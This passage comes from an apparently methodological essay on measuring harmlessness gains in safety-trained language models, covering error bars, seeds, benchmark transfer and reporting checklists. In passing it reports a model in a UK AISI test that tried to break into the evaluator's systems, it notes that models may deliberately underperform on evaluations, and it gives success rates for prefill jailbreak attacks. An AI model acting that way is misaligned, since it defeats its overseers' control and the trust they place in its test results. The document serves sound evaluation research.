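Suppose that on 500 shared prompts, b is 60 and c is 40. The gain is 4 points, with a standard error of 2.0 points. A reader who knew only the two safety rates, both near 50%, would have to treat the samples as independent and would get a standard error of 3.2 points. The gain is therefore 2.0 standard errors with pairing and 1.3 without. Even with pairing it is borderline, because 100 fair coin flips would split 60 to 40 or more unevenly 5.7% of the time.

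Wang compared a very large number of model pairs on tests of coding, mathematics and similar skills. With one response per question, the paired standard error of the difference between two models was usually about the same as the standard error of a single model's score. For scores near 50% on 500 prompts, that would be 2.2 points. This rule of thumb may not hold for harmlessness, because all the data comes from tests with correct answers.

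Zhu and colleagues tested all their models on the same 100 prompts, but we can't calculate b and c from the published rates. PORT's 13-point lead over DPO exceeds 1.96 standard errors if the two models got different verdicts on at most 45 prompts. Two unrelated models with these rates would differ on about 51, and two versions of the same Llama model probably differ on far fewer, so this lead is probably more than luck in the choice of prompts. The lead over SamS could easily be luck, even with pairing. In the most favourable case, PORT was safe on two prompts where SamS was not, and the reverse never happened. If each model were equally likely to be the safe one on each of those prompts, the same model would be safe on both half the time.

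### Near-duplicates and repeated responses

So far each prompt has counted as a separate draw. Many test sets contain several wordings of one request, however, and verdicts on them tend to agree. If every request appears in m wordings, and the verdicts on any two of them have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1) · r)

If a dataset has 100 requests in five wordings each and the safety rate is 50%, the simple formula treats them as 500 independent prompts and gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The correct standard error is 3.9 points if r, the correlation between results for wordings of the same request, is 0.5. If r is 1, it is 5.0 points, the same as for 100 prompts with no rewordings.

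Miller gives a general version for clusters of unequal size:

clustered SE² = simple SE² + (1 / n²) · sum of (s_i − mean)(s_j − mean)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same cluster, and s is an item's score. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one.

Comparisons in harmlessness datasets are also clustered. Anthropic HH has about four comparisons per conversation, and PKU-SafeRLHF has nearly four per prompt. Ranking accuracy on either dataset therefore needs a clustered standard error if the test set keeps several comparisons from the same conversation or prompt.

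Likewise, five responses to each of 100 prompts are not 500 independent observations. The simplest correct procedure is to average the five verdicts on each prompt and compute the standard error from the 100 averages. Repeated responses reduce only the noise that comes from decoding and the judge. In an example of Miller's, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. Two responses per question then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

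Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a shortcut. In the same example, each question would become all-or-nothing, which would triple the variance between questions. The test would also measure responses that users at a normal temperature don't get.

### How many prompts are enough?

Turning the formula around gives the number of prompts at which a gap equals 1.96 standard errors. For separate samples with rates of 55% and 53%, each model needs

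n = 1.96² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.53 × 0.47) / 0.02² ≈ 4,800 prompts

If the models share their prompts and get different verdicts on 20% of them, about 1,900 are enough.

Even these tests would miss a true 2-point gain about half the time, because the measured gap falls below the true one as often as above it. Miller's sample-size formula adds a margin for this. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.80, which roughly doubles the number of prompts. With safety rates near 50%, the requirements are:

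| True gain | Separate samples, prompts per model | Shared prompts, different verdicts on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 620 |
| 10 points | 390 | 150 |

With only 100 prompts, a true gain would have to be about 12 points with pairing, or 19 without, to have the same chance of detection. (Rates near 0% or 100% have smaller standard errors, but the gains still available there are smaller too.)

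### Another training run

An error bar across prompts can support a claim about two trained models. Papers usually make claims about two methods, however, and a method may produce a safer model with one random seed than with another. An error bar across prompts does not include that variation.

The closest measurement for preference training comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They gave 75 small pretrained models the same safety fine-tuning followed by DPO, twice each with different seeds. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the resulting 150 models failed to refuse adversarial prompts, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the seed used after pretraining for 19% (95% interval 11% to 37%). That seed only changed the order of the training examples, but measured in standard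 deviations, its effect was about 60% as large as that of the pretraining data. The safety examples were in the fine-tuning stage and the DPO pairs were more general, so training on harmlessness pairs could be more or less sensitive to example order.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026), which studied another kind of training, compared two seeds for three safety recipes at up to 12 checkpoints. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 percentage points for the rate of unsafe responses to harmful prompts and 8.0 percentage points for over-refusal on XSTest. An over-refusal rate from a single run may therefore be a paper's noisiest result, though readers need it to interpret the gain.

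In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless instructions with five seeds per setting and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. A small Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. Decoding noise alone would typically spread five such runs over less than 5 points, although this 9-point gap was the widest among many settings.

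Testing on more prompts can't remove variation between training runs. Suppose a model's true safety rate varies across training seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between one run of each method then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points from seeds alone. Combining this with the 2.0 points from prompts and decoding in the 500-prompt example gives a standard error of 3.5 points, so the 4-point gain falls from 2.0 standard errors to 1.2.

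Retraining is expensive, and researchers often retrain only some models. *HARC* reports three seeds for its own method but one for each rival, so a rival's single run could still have been unlucky. Manoranjan and colleagues couldn't afford to retrain all their models, so they generated responses to 50 prompts five times instead. They acknowledge that this doesn't replace retraining.

Zhu and colleagues report results from three seeds on AlpacaFarm. With Llama 2 7B, PORT's win rate was 67.6% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and SamS's was 64.8% with a standard deviation of 0.9. The standard error of the 2.8-point gap is √((1.8² + 0.9²) / 3) = 1.2 points, so the gap is 2.4 standard errors. This is below the threshold for a standard t-test, which is at least 2.78 with three runs per method, rather than the 1.96 that applies with many, because three runs give only a rough estimate of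 a standard deviation. PORT's lead over DPO is 9 standard errors, well above the threshold. With Qwen3-4B, SamS was ahead of PORT by 0.2 points.

### The best of ten

A researcher who tests several methods and reports only the best tends to report one whose score was raised by chance. If ten equally good methods, each with a true safety rate of 50%, are tested on separate sets of 500 prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of 2.24 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best measured rate will be about 3.4 points too high on average. If all ten methods are tested on the same prompts and any two get different verdicts on 20% of them, some of the chance error is common to all ten, and the average excess is about 2.2 points.

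The same thing happens when a researcher picks the best of ten checkpoints or settings by their test scores. Choosing on one set of prompts and reporting the result on another avoids this. Zhu and colleagues did so for PORT's two settings, trying nine combinations on separate validation data and keeping the best for the test.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much chance inflates the top score on 14 public benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. They then scaled the result to the full benchmark. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, and 7 of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than that. To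 test the method, they chose winners on half the tasks and scored them on the other half. Correcting for the estimated inflation reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

Repeated selection on a small set can inflate a gain much more. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems that generate new instructions for a model over many rounds and keep the ones that score best. Gains measured on the items used for selection were too high by 10.8 points with a small set and by 1.8 points with a larger one. Scoring the final instructions on fresh items removed the bias.

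### PORT's safety rates as a group

The safety rates of Zhu and colleagues' ten methods range from 41% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Ten equally good methods tested on separate sets of 100 prompts would have a standard deviation of about 5 points. On shared prompts it would be nearer 3, so some of the differences between the methods are probably real, but the order of neighbouring methods means little. PORT leads by 2 points, and the best of ten equally good methods would lead the second by about 2 or 3 points through chance alone.

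The best evidence for PORT is that its lead recurs. Zhu and colleagues repeated the main experiment with 20% of the labels flipped, with 40% flipped, and with a kind of noise that mostly affects close pairs. PORT came first in all four settings, by 2, 2, 5 and 5 points. If the ten methods were equally good and the settings independent, a given method would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning all four. The settings aren't independent, since a method that happens to suit these 100 prompts benefits every time. Still, four wins with newly trained models are much more convincing than a single 2-point lead.

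The Anthropic HH table has no error bars. Zhu and colleagues answer "yes" to the error-bar question in the paper's checklist and refer to this table, but the deviations are in the AlpacaFarm table.

The table also has less scatter than one would expect. All ten methods lie within 0.2 points of a line on which the GPT-4 win rate rises by 0.83 points for each additional safe response, although a win rate from at most 100 prompts has a standard error of nearly 5 points. Some agreement is natural because GPT-4 and the safety classifier judged the same responses, but GPT-4 was judging overall quality against the SFT model's responses, which should have scattered the win rates by more than a fraction of a point. With the verdicts on individual prompts, one could find the source of this regularity and obtain the b and c needed for a paired comparison.

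## Does a gain on the dataset carry over to other prompts and to real use?

A good error bar on a result from 500 BeaverTails prompts gives a rough range for the result on another 500. But users' requests don't come from BeaverTails, so testing on more of its prompts can't show how the model handles those requests.

### What the test prompts look like

A typical BeaverTails prompt is one question, and the prompts average 13.6 words. They have no earlier conversation behind them because Ji and colleagues used only the opening questions of red-teaming conversations, including some that Anthropic published in 2022. Alpaca-7B's responses average about 61 words in the first version of the dataset.

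Language models wrote most of the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, with Alpaca3-70B writing 63.6% and an uncensored chat model 14.0%. For each harm category, Ji and colleagues gave the models guidelines and examples and asked for three prompts ranging from minor to severe harm. Alpaca3-70B then added context to make the prompts longer and more varied. The prompts cover the 19 categories well, but how often each category appears reflects the researchers' plan, not how often users ask about it.

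Prompts written for safety tests also read differently from ordinary ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two popular collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chat models. On one measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.19 with one another and 0.055 with the users' queries. Ordinary queries cover many subjects, so they would probably score low against any collection with a single theme. Kaur adds that these queries represent ordinary use rather than deliberate misuse, and that the benchmarks might closely resemble real attacks. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

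Single questions are particularly unlike long conversations and the work of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In a long conversation, a user can approach a harmful request gradually, through messages that each look innocent. An agent can do harm without writing anything harmful. If someone asks an agent to deal with the barking dog from the earlier example, it could order the sleeping pills without ever mentioning a dose. Anthropic HH contains conversations of several turns, but its labels compare pieces of text rather than actions.

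The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a real case of a harmful action that a question-and-answer test could not have recorded. AISI was testing a model on a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

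### Do models refuse harmful requests from other collections?

Carrying over to other harmful requests is a more modest goal than carrying over to real use, and researchers can test it directly. Kumar and Smith took versions of three models without their built-in safety training and trained them with plain DPO on cleaned pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic HH. They then measured harmful-response rates on three outside benchmarks. The table shows each rate before and after training, averaged over three training seeds, next to the model's ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from the dataset:

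| Model | Ranking accuracy | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | SorryBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 88.9% | 93.8% → 15.6% | 92.7% → 22.1% | 90.0% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1% | 94.4% → 45.9% | 86.3% → 33.3% | 85.3% → 35.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 83.6% | 73.1% → 2.1% | 74.3% → 10.9% | 74.2% → 17.8% |

The training reduced harmful responses in all nine cases, by at least 48 percentage points. But after training on the same data, Yi gave harmful responses to 2% of AdvBench prompts and Qwen to 46%. Ranking accuracy did not predict this difference, since Yi had the lowest accuracy and also the lowest harmful-response rates. Results also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points for Qwen on AdvBench.

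These benchmarks differ from the training data. Kumar and Smith trained a classifier to tell benchmark prompts from training prompts. Given one of each, it would pick out the benchmark prompt 96% to 99.8% of the time, compared with 50.3% for two samples of the training data.

Sometimes none of the gain carries over to other prompts. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small Brazilian Portuguese model trained with DPO reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training pairs but refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts. The paper attributes this to a small dataset and the model's strong initial tendency to comply. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes severe overfitting as a general problem of safety training. It attributes some of the lost safety to an imbalance in how well models learn from the preferred and the rejected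 responses.

### Why the first words matter

One method has produced a very large gain on prompts from outside the dataset by changing which part of each response the model learns from. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in a response, so the first five words of a 200-word response have little influence on the total. But when a model writes, those words largely determine the rest, and a response that begins with "I can't help" seldom goes on to give harmful instructions.

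*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy called POET, which cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. If the warning about the sleeping pill has 20 words and the dosage has 60, the last 40 words of the dosage are left out of training, which gives the opening more weight.

They trained two models on PKU-SafeRLHF, with and without POET, and had the classifier Llama Guard 3 label responses to about 500 AdvBench instructions:

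| Model | Safe responses, plain DPO | Safe responses, DPO with POET | Gain | Relative fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.2% | 82.1% | 36.9 points | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.3% | 87.3% | 9.0 points | 41% |

Llama had fewer harmful responses left to remove, which explains part of the difference in points. But POET also removed a smaller fraction of them, so neither the point gain nor the fractional reduction on one model would have predicted the result on the other. The baseline is plain DPO on the same data, so the table shows the benefit of POET over DPO, not of preference training as a whole.

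Xiao and colleagues think POET suits safety data because safe responses usually start by refusing and unsafe ones by complying. This is plausible, but they used general chat data to measure how early quality differences appear. AdvBench also contains only harmful instructions, so interpreting the result requires a separate test of whether the model refuses harmless ones.

A defence that depends on the first words of a response is also weak against anyone who can choose those words. Kumar and Smith tried attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful response and leave the model to continue it. These succeeded between 34% and 60% of the time against the models trained with plain DPO, and between 15% and 29% of the time against models trained with Kumar and Smith's own method, which trains on easy pairs before hard ones and updates the reference model between stages. Their method also made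 unsafe words less likely deep into a response.

### Do rankings of methods carry over?

Differences between rival methods are usually smaller than differences between a trained and an untrained model, and they may be more fragile. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Safe RLHF limits the mean cost, which allows very safe responses to offset harmful ones. The paper's method, RAD, addresses this weakness by using the whole distribution of costs.

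To see how it works, imagine sorting 100 responses from the starting model by cost, doing the same for the trained model, and comparing the two lists rank by rank. If the trained model's cost is no higher at any rank, its distribution is better in a strong sense that statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. Its median response is no worse, and neither is its worst one. RAD's training constraint is

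average over all ranks of max(starting model's cost − trained model's cost, 0) ≥ κ

with κ set to 10 in the experiments. This is weaker than full dominance, because ranks where the trained model got worse count as zero. Suppose the starting model's costs are all 0, and the trained model has nine responses at −12 and one at +8. The average improvement is 10.8, so the constraint holds even though the worst response became more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee of lower risk requires that such reversals disappear, which they say typically happens as training proceeds. They also tried versions of RAD that give more weight to the expensive end of the distribution.

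The experiment used a small Qwen model and the BeaverTails data. On BeaverTails test prompts, the cost model from training labelled the responses. On HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini compared each model with Safe RLHF. These are the results for four of the seven versions:

| Version of RAD | Safe responses on BeaverTails | HarmBench wins, ties and losses against Safe RLHF | Win rate, each tie as half a win |
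|---|---|---|---|
| Weight only on the highest costs | 97% | 29%, 47%, 25% | 52% |
| Weight rising steeply with cost | 96% | 28%, 52%, 20% | 54% |
| Equal weight | 92% | 38%, 22%, 40% | 49% |
| Weight around a single rank | 88% | 40%, 29%, 32% | 54% |

(Safe RLHF itself scored 93% on BeaverTails.)

The version with the lowest score on BeaverTails ties for the best win rate on HarmBench, while the version that did best on BeaverTails comes third. This change in order may not be due to the prompts, because the two tests also used different judges and measures, and the win rates had standard deviations of 6 to 11 points across three seeds. Even so, the BeaverTails order is a poor basis for choosing among these versions.

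The gain over the starting model is much more robust. Safe RLHF raised the share of safe responses on BeaverTails from 55% to 93%. On HarmBench, with different prompts and a different judge, it still beat the starting model on 68% of prompts and lost on 12%.

### Gains that disappear after further training

Developers often train a finished model further, for example on medical questions or customer-service conversations. Harmless data of this kind can undo a safety gain. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with two chat models that already had safety training. They gave one copy of each additional training on about 10,000 harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, paired with refusals. Then they fine-tuned all the models on 100 harmless instructions and measured harmful-response rates on HEx-PHI:

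| Model | Extra refusal training | Before fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% |

(LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.)

Before fine-tuning, the extra refusal training looks completely successful on both models. After full fine-tuning, Llama is safer with the extra training, while Qwen is slightly less safe. After LoRA fine-tuning, the effect reverses for both models. The 0% figures alone therefore couldn't have predicted which copy would be safer after a customer fine-tuned it.

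Full fine-tuning lowered the refusal-trained Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63% to 47%. But the corresponding Qwen model lost only 5 points on MMLU while its harmful-response rate rose by 67 points, so a general loss of ability isn't the main explanation. Guo and colleagues used supervised training on refusals, so results might be better or worse for models trained on preference pairs.

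LoRA doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. With 5,000 harmless examples instead of 100, the refusal-trained models reached 31% and 17% with LoRA. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also reports that after LoRA fine-tuning on harmless instructions, three models of different sizes had harmfulness scores between 0.20 and 0.30 on HEx-PHI, substantially higher than before. Pruning the models before fine-tuning kept the scores between 0.04 and 0.15.

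The fine-tuned models seem to retain their safety training. Guo and colleagues copied the last layer's internal state from the safe Llama into the fine-tuned one at the start of a response, which restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. After the 100-example fine-tuning, ten safety examples brought the harmful-response rate back to 0%. Starting each response with an apology lowered the refusal-trained Llama's rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. Some of that drop could come from the judge, GPT-4o mini, which strongly favoured apologies in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety comparisons.

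### What an average can hide

A harmful-response rate can fall overall while one kind of harm becomes more common. Here is a made-up example with two groups of prompts:

| Prompts | Share of the test | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common group | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| Rare group | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| All | 100% | 18.5% | 6% |

The total falls by two thirds, although harmful responses to the rare group triple. Whether users benefit depends on what they ask. With equal numbers of prompts from each group, the rate of harmful responses would fall only from 12.5% to 10%. If the rare group made up 60% of real requests, both models would have a rate of 11%, and above 60% the new model would be more harmful.

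Severity can reverse the verdict too. Suppose the common group consists of requests for insults and the rare group of requests for help with poisoning people. Count each harmful response in the common group as 1 and each one in the rare group as w. The harm per 100 test prompts is then

- before: 18 + 0.5w
- after: 4.5 + 1.5w

Weighted harm is the same before and after if help with poisoning is 13.5 times as bad as an insult (w = 13.5). If it is 20 times as bad, weighted harm rises from 28 to 34.5, even though the rate of harmful responses falls from 18.5% to 6%.

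PKU-SafeRLHF has three severity levels but no numerical weights, so researchers would have to choose and defend their own. They would also need a judge that can identify severity. Ji and colleagues' classifier for this dataset flags 94% of unsafe responses but assigns only 64% of the severe ones to the severe level. It also labels some milder responses severe, so it undercounts severe responses by only about 10% overall. These errors may be tolerable for a weighted average, but not for finding the worst responses.

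Kumar and Smith's experiment shows with real data how the mix of prompts affects the rate of harmful responses. They called a harm category thinly covered if it made up less than 5% of the training prompts. After plain DPO, the three models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of benchmark prompts in the thinly covered categories and 16.5% in the others. Thinly covered categories make up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the benchmark prompts, so the overall rate is about 22% with the benchmark mix and would be about 18% with the training mix. For example, requests about malware and cyberattacks make up 2% of the training prompts and 12% of the benchmark prompts, and their harmful-response rate is 24%.

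Results can also differ within a single category of harm. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese designed to elicit hate speech against 16 minority groups. They applied the same four styles of attack to every group and tested 14 models. Within a single model, the share of attacks it withstood differed by up to 42% depending on the group, and larger models had wider gaps. A benchmark that reports one rate for "identity hate" would not show these differences. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, because each group's were based on different samples of hate speech.

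Brito and colleagues used DPO to train a model with about a billion parameters on some of these prompts. Its resistance improved strongly for groups and attack styles that were absent from the training data. A model can therefore improve on a category that its training data barely covers.

### What zero failures can prove

Some harms are so serious that even a low rate matters, and a test may then find no failures at all. Suppose a model gives no harmful response to n independent prompts. If its true harmful-response rate on such prompts is p, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

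(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this gives 298.1, so 299 prompts with no failures bound the failure rate below 1%. Bounding it below 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is roughly 3 / n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The formula works for any event that never occurred in a test. The Portuguese model that refused none of 16 prompts could still have a refusal rate as high as 17%. Kaur calculates that a model that gives no harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts could still have a harmful-response rate of up to 0.57%. At a rate just below that, a million similar requests would produce more than 5,000 harmful responses.

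If a test of 300 prompts consists of 100 requests worded three ways each, and the three wordings of a request always get the same verdict, the bound is 3%, not 1%.

Kaur goes a step further and asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Take two hypotheses, a higher harm rate and a lower one. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

((1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate))^n

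For rates of 1% and 0.5% and 520 prompts, the factor is 0.07, so someone who started with even odds would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%. The same clean result is therefore good evidence about fairly common harms but almost useless for rare ones.

A tester needs 458 clean prompts to cut the odds to a tenth if the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and about 460,000 if it is one in 100,000. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical limit and concludes that no fixed set of prompts can provide this much evidence about the rarest harms. Kaur still rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, because existing ones are large enough to certify a rate of around 1%.

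Kaur finds that when harm is fairly common, a clean result, with no failures, carries more evidence than a single failure. If a tester is comparing possible failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, they should expect about 5 failures in 520 prompts at the higher rate and about 3 at the lower, so even a single failure favours the lower rate, and a clean result favours it more. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure favours the higher rate and raises its probability from 50% to 61%.

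Showing that a new model is safer than an old one is also much harder than bounding one model's rate. Kaur calculates that a two-sided test would need about 4,670 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

The meaning of a rate depends on what the tester counted. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a reference refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, so between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%. Users would care about this rate per response because they receive individual responses.

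Skilled testers who adapt to a model can learn more from far fewer attempts than a fixed set of prompts would require. Suppose a team's campaign, which counts as one trial however many messages it contains, elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match this if unsafe models responded harmfully 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05%. But a team that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones learns little from a failure. To know how much they can learn from a failed campaign, testers must try the procedure on models whose safety they already know, and Kaur found that developers almost never report doing this.

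These bounds apply only to the kind of prompt tested. A model could pass 3,000 short questions and still give a harmful response in every long conversation, and the 0.1% bound on the short questions would still be correct. To apply that bound to real use, we need a separate reason to think that the tested prompts resemble real ones, or that the model is equally cautious however a prompt is worded.

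The bounds also assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Kaur warns that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, and a clean result from such a model is weaker evidence than the formulas imply.

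## What should a report of a harmlessness gain contain?

A report of a harmlessness gain should let readers work out what changed, by how much and on which prompts. Nine items cover the problems described so far:

1. The exact claim, with its unit, the prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the decoding settings, because "12%" alone could describe several different changes.
2. The baseline, trained on the same preference pairs, because filtering the pairs can raise the safety rate with no change of method.
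3. Both models' harmful-response rates on the same prompts, since neither a win rate nor a relative change shows how much harm is left.
4. Both models' refusal rates on benign prompts, because a model that refuses everything looks harmless.
5. The judge, its version and its full instructions, because the same judge can make ten times as many errors under different instructions.
6. The judge's sensitivity and specificity on each model's own responses, because a judge that is more lenient with one model can create a gain.
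7. A paired interval for the gain and the result of every training run, since the interval covers luck in the choice of prompts but not luck in training.
8. Results by harm category and severity, because the total can fall while the worst kind of harm becomes more common.
9. At least one test set and one judge unrelated to the training data, since a scorer trained on the same labels repeats their mistakes.

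The number of responses per prompt can more than double a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 requests at a very high temperature, and the judge flagged at least one response for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, which used one response per request and a different but probably similar judge, had reported 31% for the same model and requests.

Researchers should also publish the verdict on every response, which takes almost no extra work. Readers could then compute a paired interval themselves or apply another tie rule. Chouldechova and colleagues often found success rates that were ambiguously defined and came without code for calculating them. They ran new experiments partly because the logged data from earlier work wasn't detailed enough to reanalyse.

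### Matching the evidence to the claim

A modest claim doesn't need all nine items:

| Claim | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Preferred by this judge" | A win rate with its baseline, tie rule and paired interval; the judge's version and instructions; both orders of every pair |
| "Fewer harmful responses on these prompts" | Both models' harmful-response rates on the same prompts; human labels on a random sample of each model's responses; a paired interval for the gain |
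| "Safer without more refusal" | Everything in the row above; both models' refusal rates on benign prompts, with an interval that rules out an important rise |
| "Safer in use" | Everything in the row above; requests sampled from real use, including long conversations and agents' actions; results by category and severity; the system prompt and filters that users will get; attacks by skilled testers |

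Any of these claims also needs several training runs if it is about a method and not just about two trained models.

A bad test can easily seem to support the claim "without more refusal". On 50 benign prompts, even a real rise in refusals would usually not be statistically significant, and a careless author could report "no significant increase". The author should instead state the largest acceptable rise in advance and show that the confidence interval for the rise falls below it. Suppose the limit is 2 percentage points, the two models truly refuse equally often, and they differ on 4% of benign prompts. The author then needs about 800 prompts for an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point rise.

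### "Improves harmlessness by 12%"

Suppose an abstract says a new method "improves harmlessness by 12%" over DPO. The results section shows that a judge rated 75% of the DPO model's responses harmless and 84% of the new model's. The 12% is the relative rise, since 84 / 75 = 1.12. The abstract could equally have reported a gain of 9 percentage points or a 36% fall in harmful responses, from 25% to 16%.

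A fuller set of results might look like this:

| | DPO | New method | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses according to the judge (2,000 held-out prompts) | 25% | 16% | −9 points (−11 to −7) |
| Judge's sensitivity (400 human-labelled responses per model) | 96% | 97% | |
| Judge's specificity (same responses) | 81% | 67% | |
| Harmful responses after correction | 27% | 21% | −6 points (−10 to −2) |
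| Severely harmful responses among the 400 | 12 | 11 | |
| Refusals of 500 benign prompts | 6% | 9% | +3 points (+1 to +5) |
| Harmful responses to 300 prompts from an unrelated benchmark, with a second judge | 34% | 31% | −3 points (−7 to +1) |

The correction comes from the 400 labelled responses per model. For the DPO model, the judge passed 20 harmful responses and flagged 12 harmless ones, so its pass rate was 2 points too high. For the new model, it passed 28 harmful responses and flagged 8 harmless ones, so its pass rate was 5 points too high. The difference between these two errors accounts for 3 points of the 9-point gain.

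The corrected gain has a standard error of 2.2 points, nearly all of it from the human-labelled sample. More test prompts would hardly narrow the interval, but more human labels would. (The calculation assumes that the judge gives the two models different verdicts on 17% of prompts, and that its mistakes on the two models fall on different prompts.)

The abstract could then say:

> Compared with DPO on the same preference pairs, our method lowers the harmful-response rate on held-out prompts from 27% to 21%, a fall of 6 points (95% interval 2 to 10). Before correction for judge error, the falls in three pairs of training runs were 7, 9 and 11 points. The new model's refusal rate on benign prompts is 3 points higher. We found no clear reduction in severe harm or in harmful responses to an unrelated benchmark.

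This supports the claim "fewer harmful responses on these prompts" but not "safer without more refusal", because the interval for the change in refusals lies entirely above zero.

### Published checklists

Fiedler published a seven-item checklist for judge-based evaluations in May 2026:

1. Say what quantity the result estimates, and whether it is a raw judge score or a corrected one.
2. Treat a single model's score and a comparison of two models as separate tasks.
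3. Say how many human labels the correction uses, and whether both models share them.
4. Give confidence intervals and say which kinds of randomness they cover.
5. Report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J (their sum minus one).
6. For a comparison, report the difference in J between the models, with its interval.
7. Weaken the claim if these figures look bad.

The last item is also a reason not to try several corrections and keep the one with the most favourable result. Researchers still need some correction, because in all four of Fiedler's comparisons, across two subjects and two judges, the raw scores wrongly put Gemma significantly behind Qwen.

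In the invented example, J is 0.77 for the DPO model and 0.64 for the new model. The difference is 0.13, with an interval from just above 0 to 0.26. By Fiedler's standard, this is a strong warning against using one set of error rates for both models.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, compare only quantities that could support their conclusion, and check that complying with each test prompt would count as harm. They also recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and, where relevant, for each method of attack.

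Their example of two systems that both misbehave in exactly half of all attempts shows why one overall accuracy figure isn't enough. The judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, but its labels give success rates of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures fit a judge that catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% of the second system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones. A reader who saw only "80% accurate on both" would have no reason to suspect that the judge's errors produced the entire 14-point gap.

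Zhou and colleagues advise researchers to restyle the responses they are about to score, run the judge again, and report the share of changed verdicts next to the safety score. Their data also supports using a second judge. All eight judges agreed on only 55.5% of the original responses, and they disagreed about which of the four models was safest.

None of these lists includes refusal rates on benign prompts, several training runs or a breakdown by severity. The omissions are understandable, because Fiedler's and Zhou's lists are about judges and Chouldechova's group is writing about attacks in general. But a researcher could follow all the lists and still present a model that refuses too much as an improvement in harmlessness.

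### What developers report

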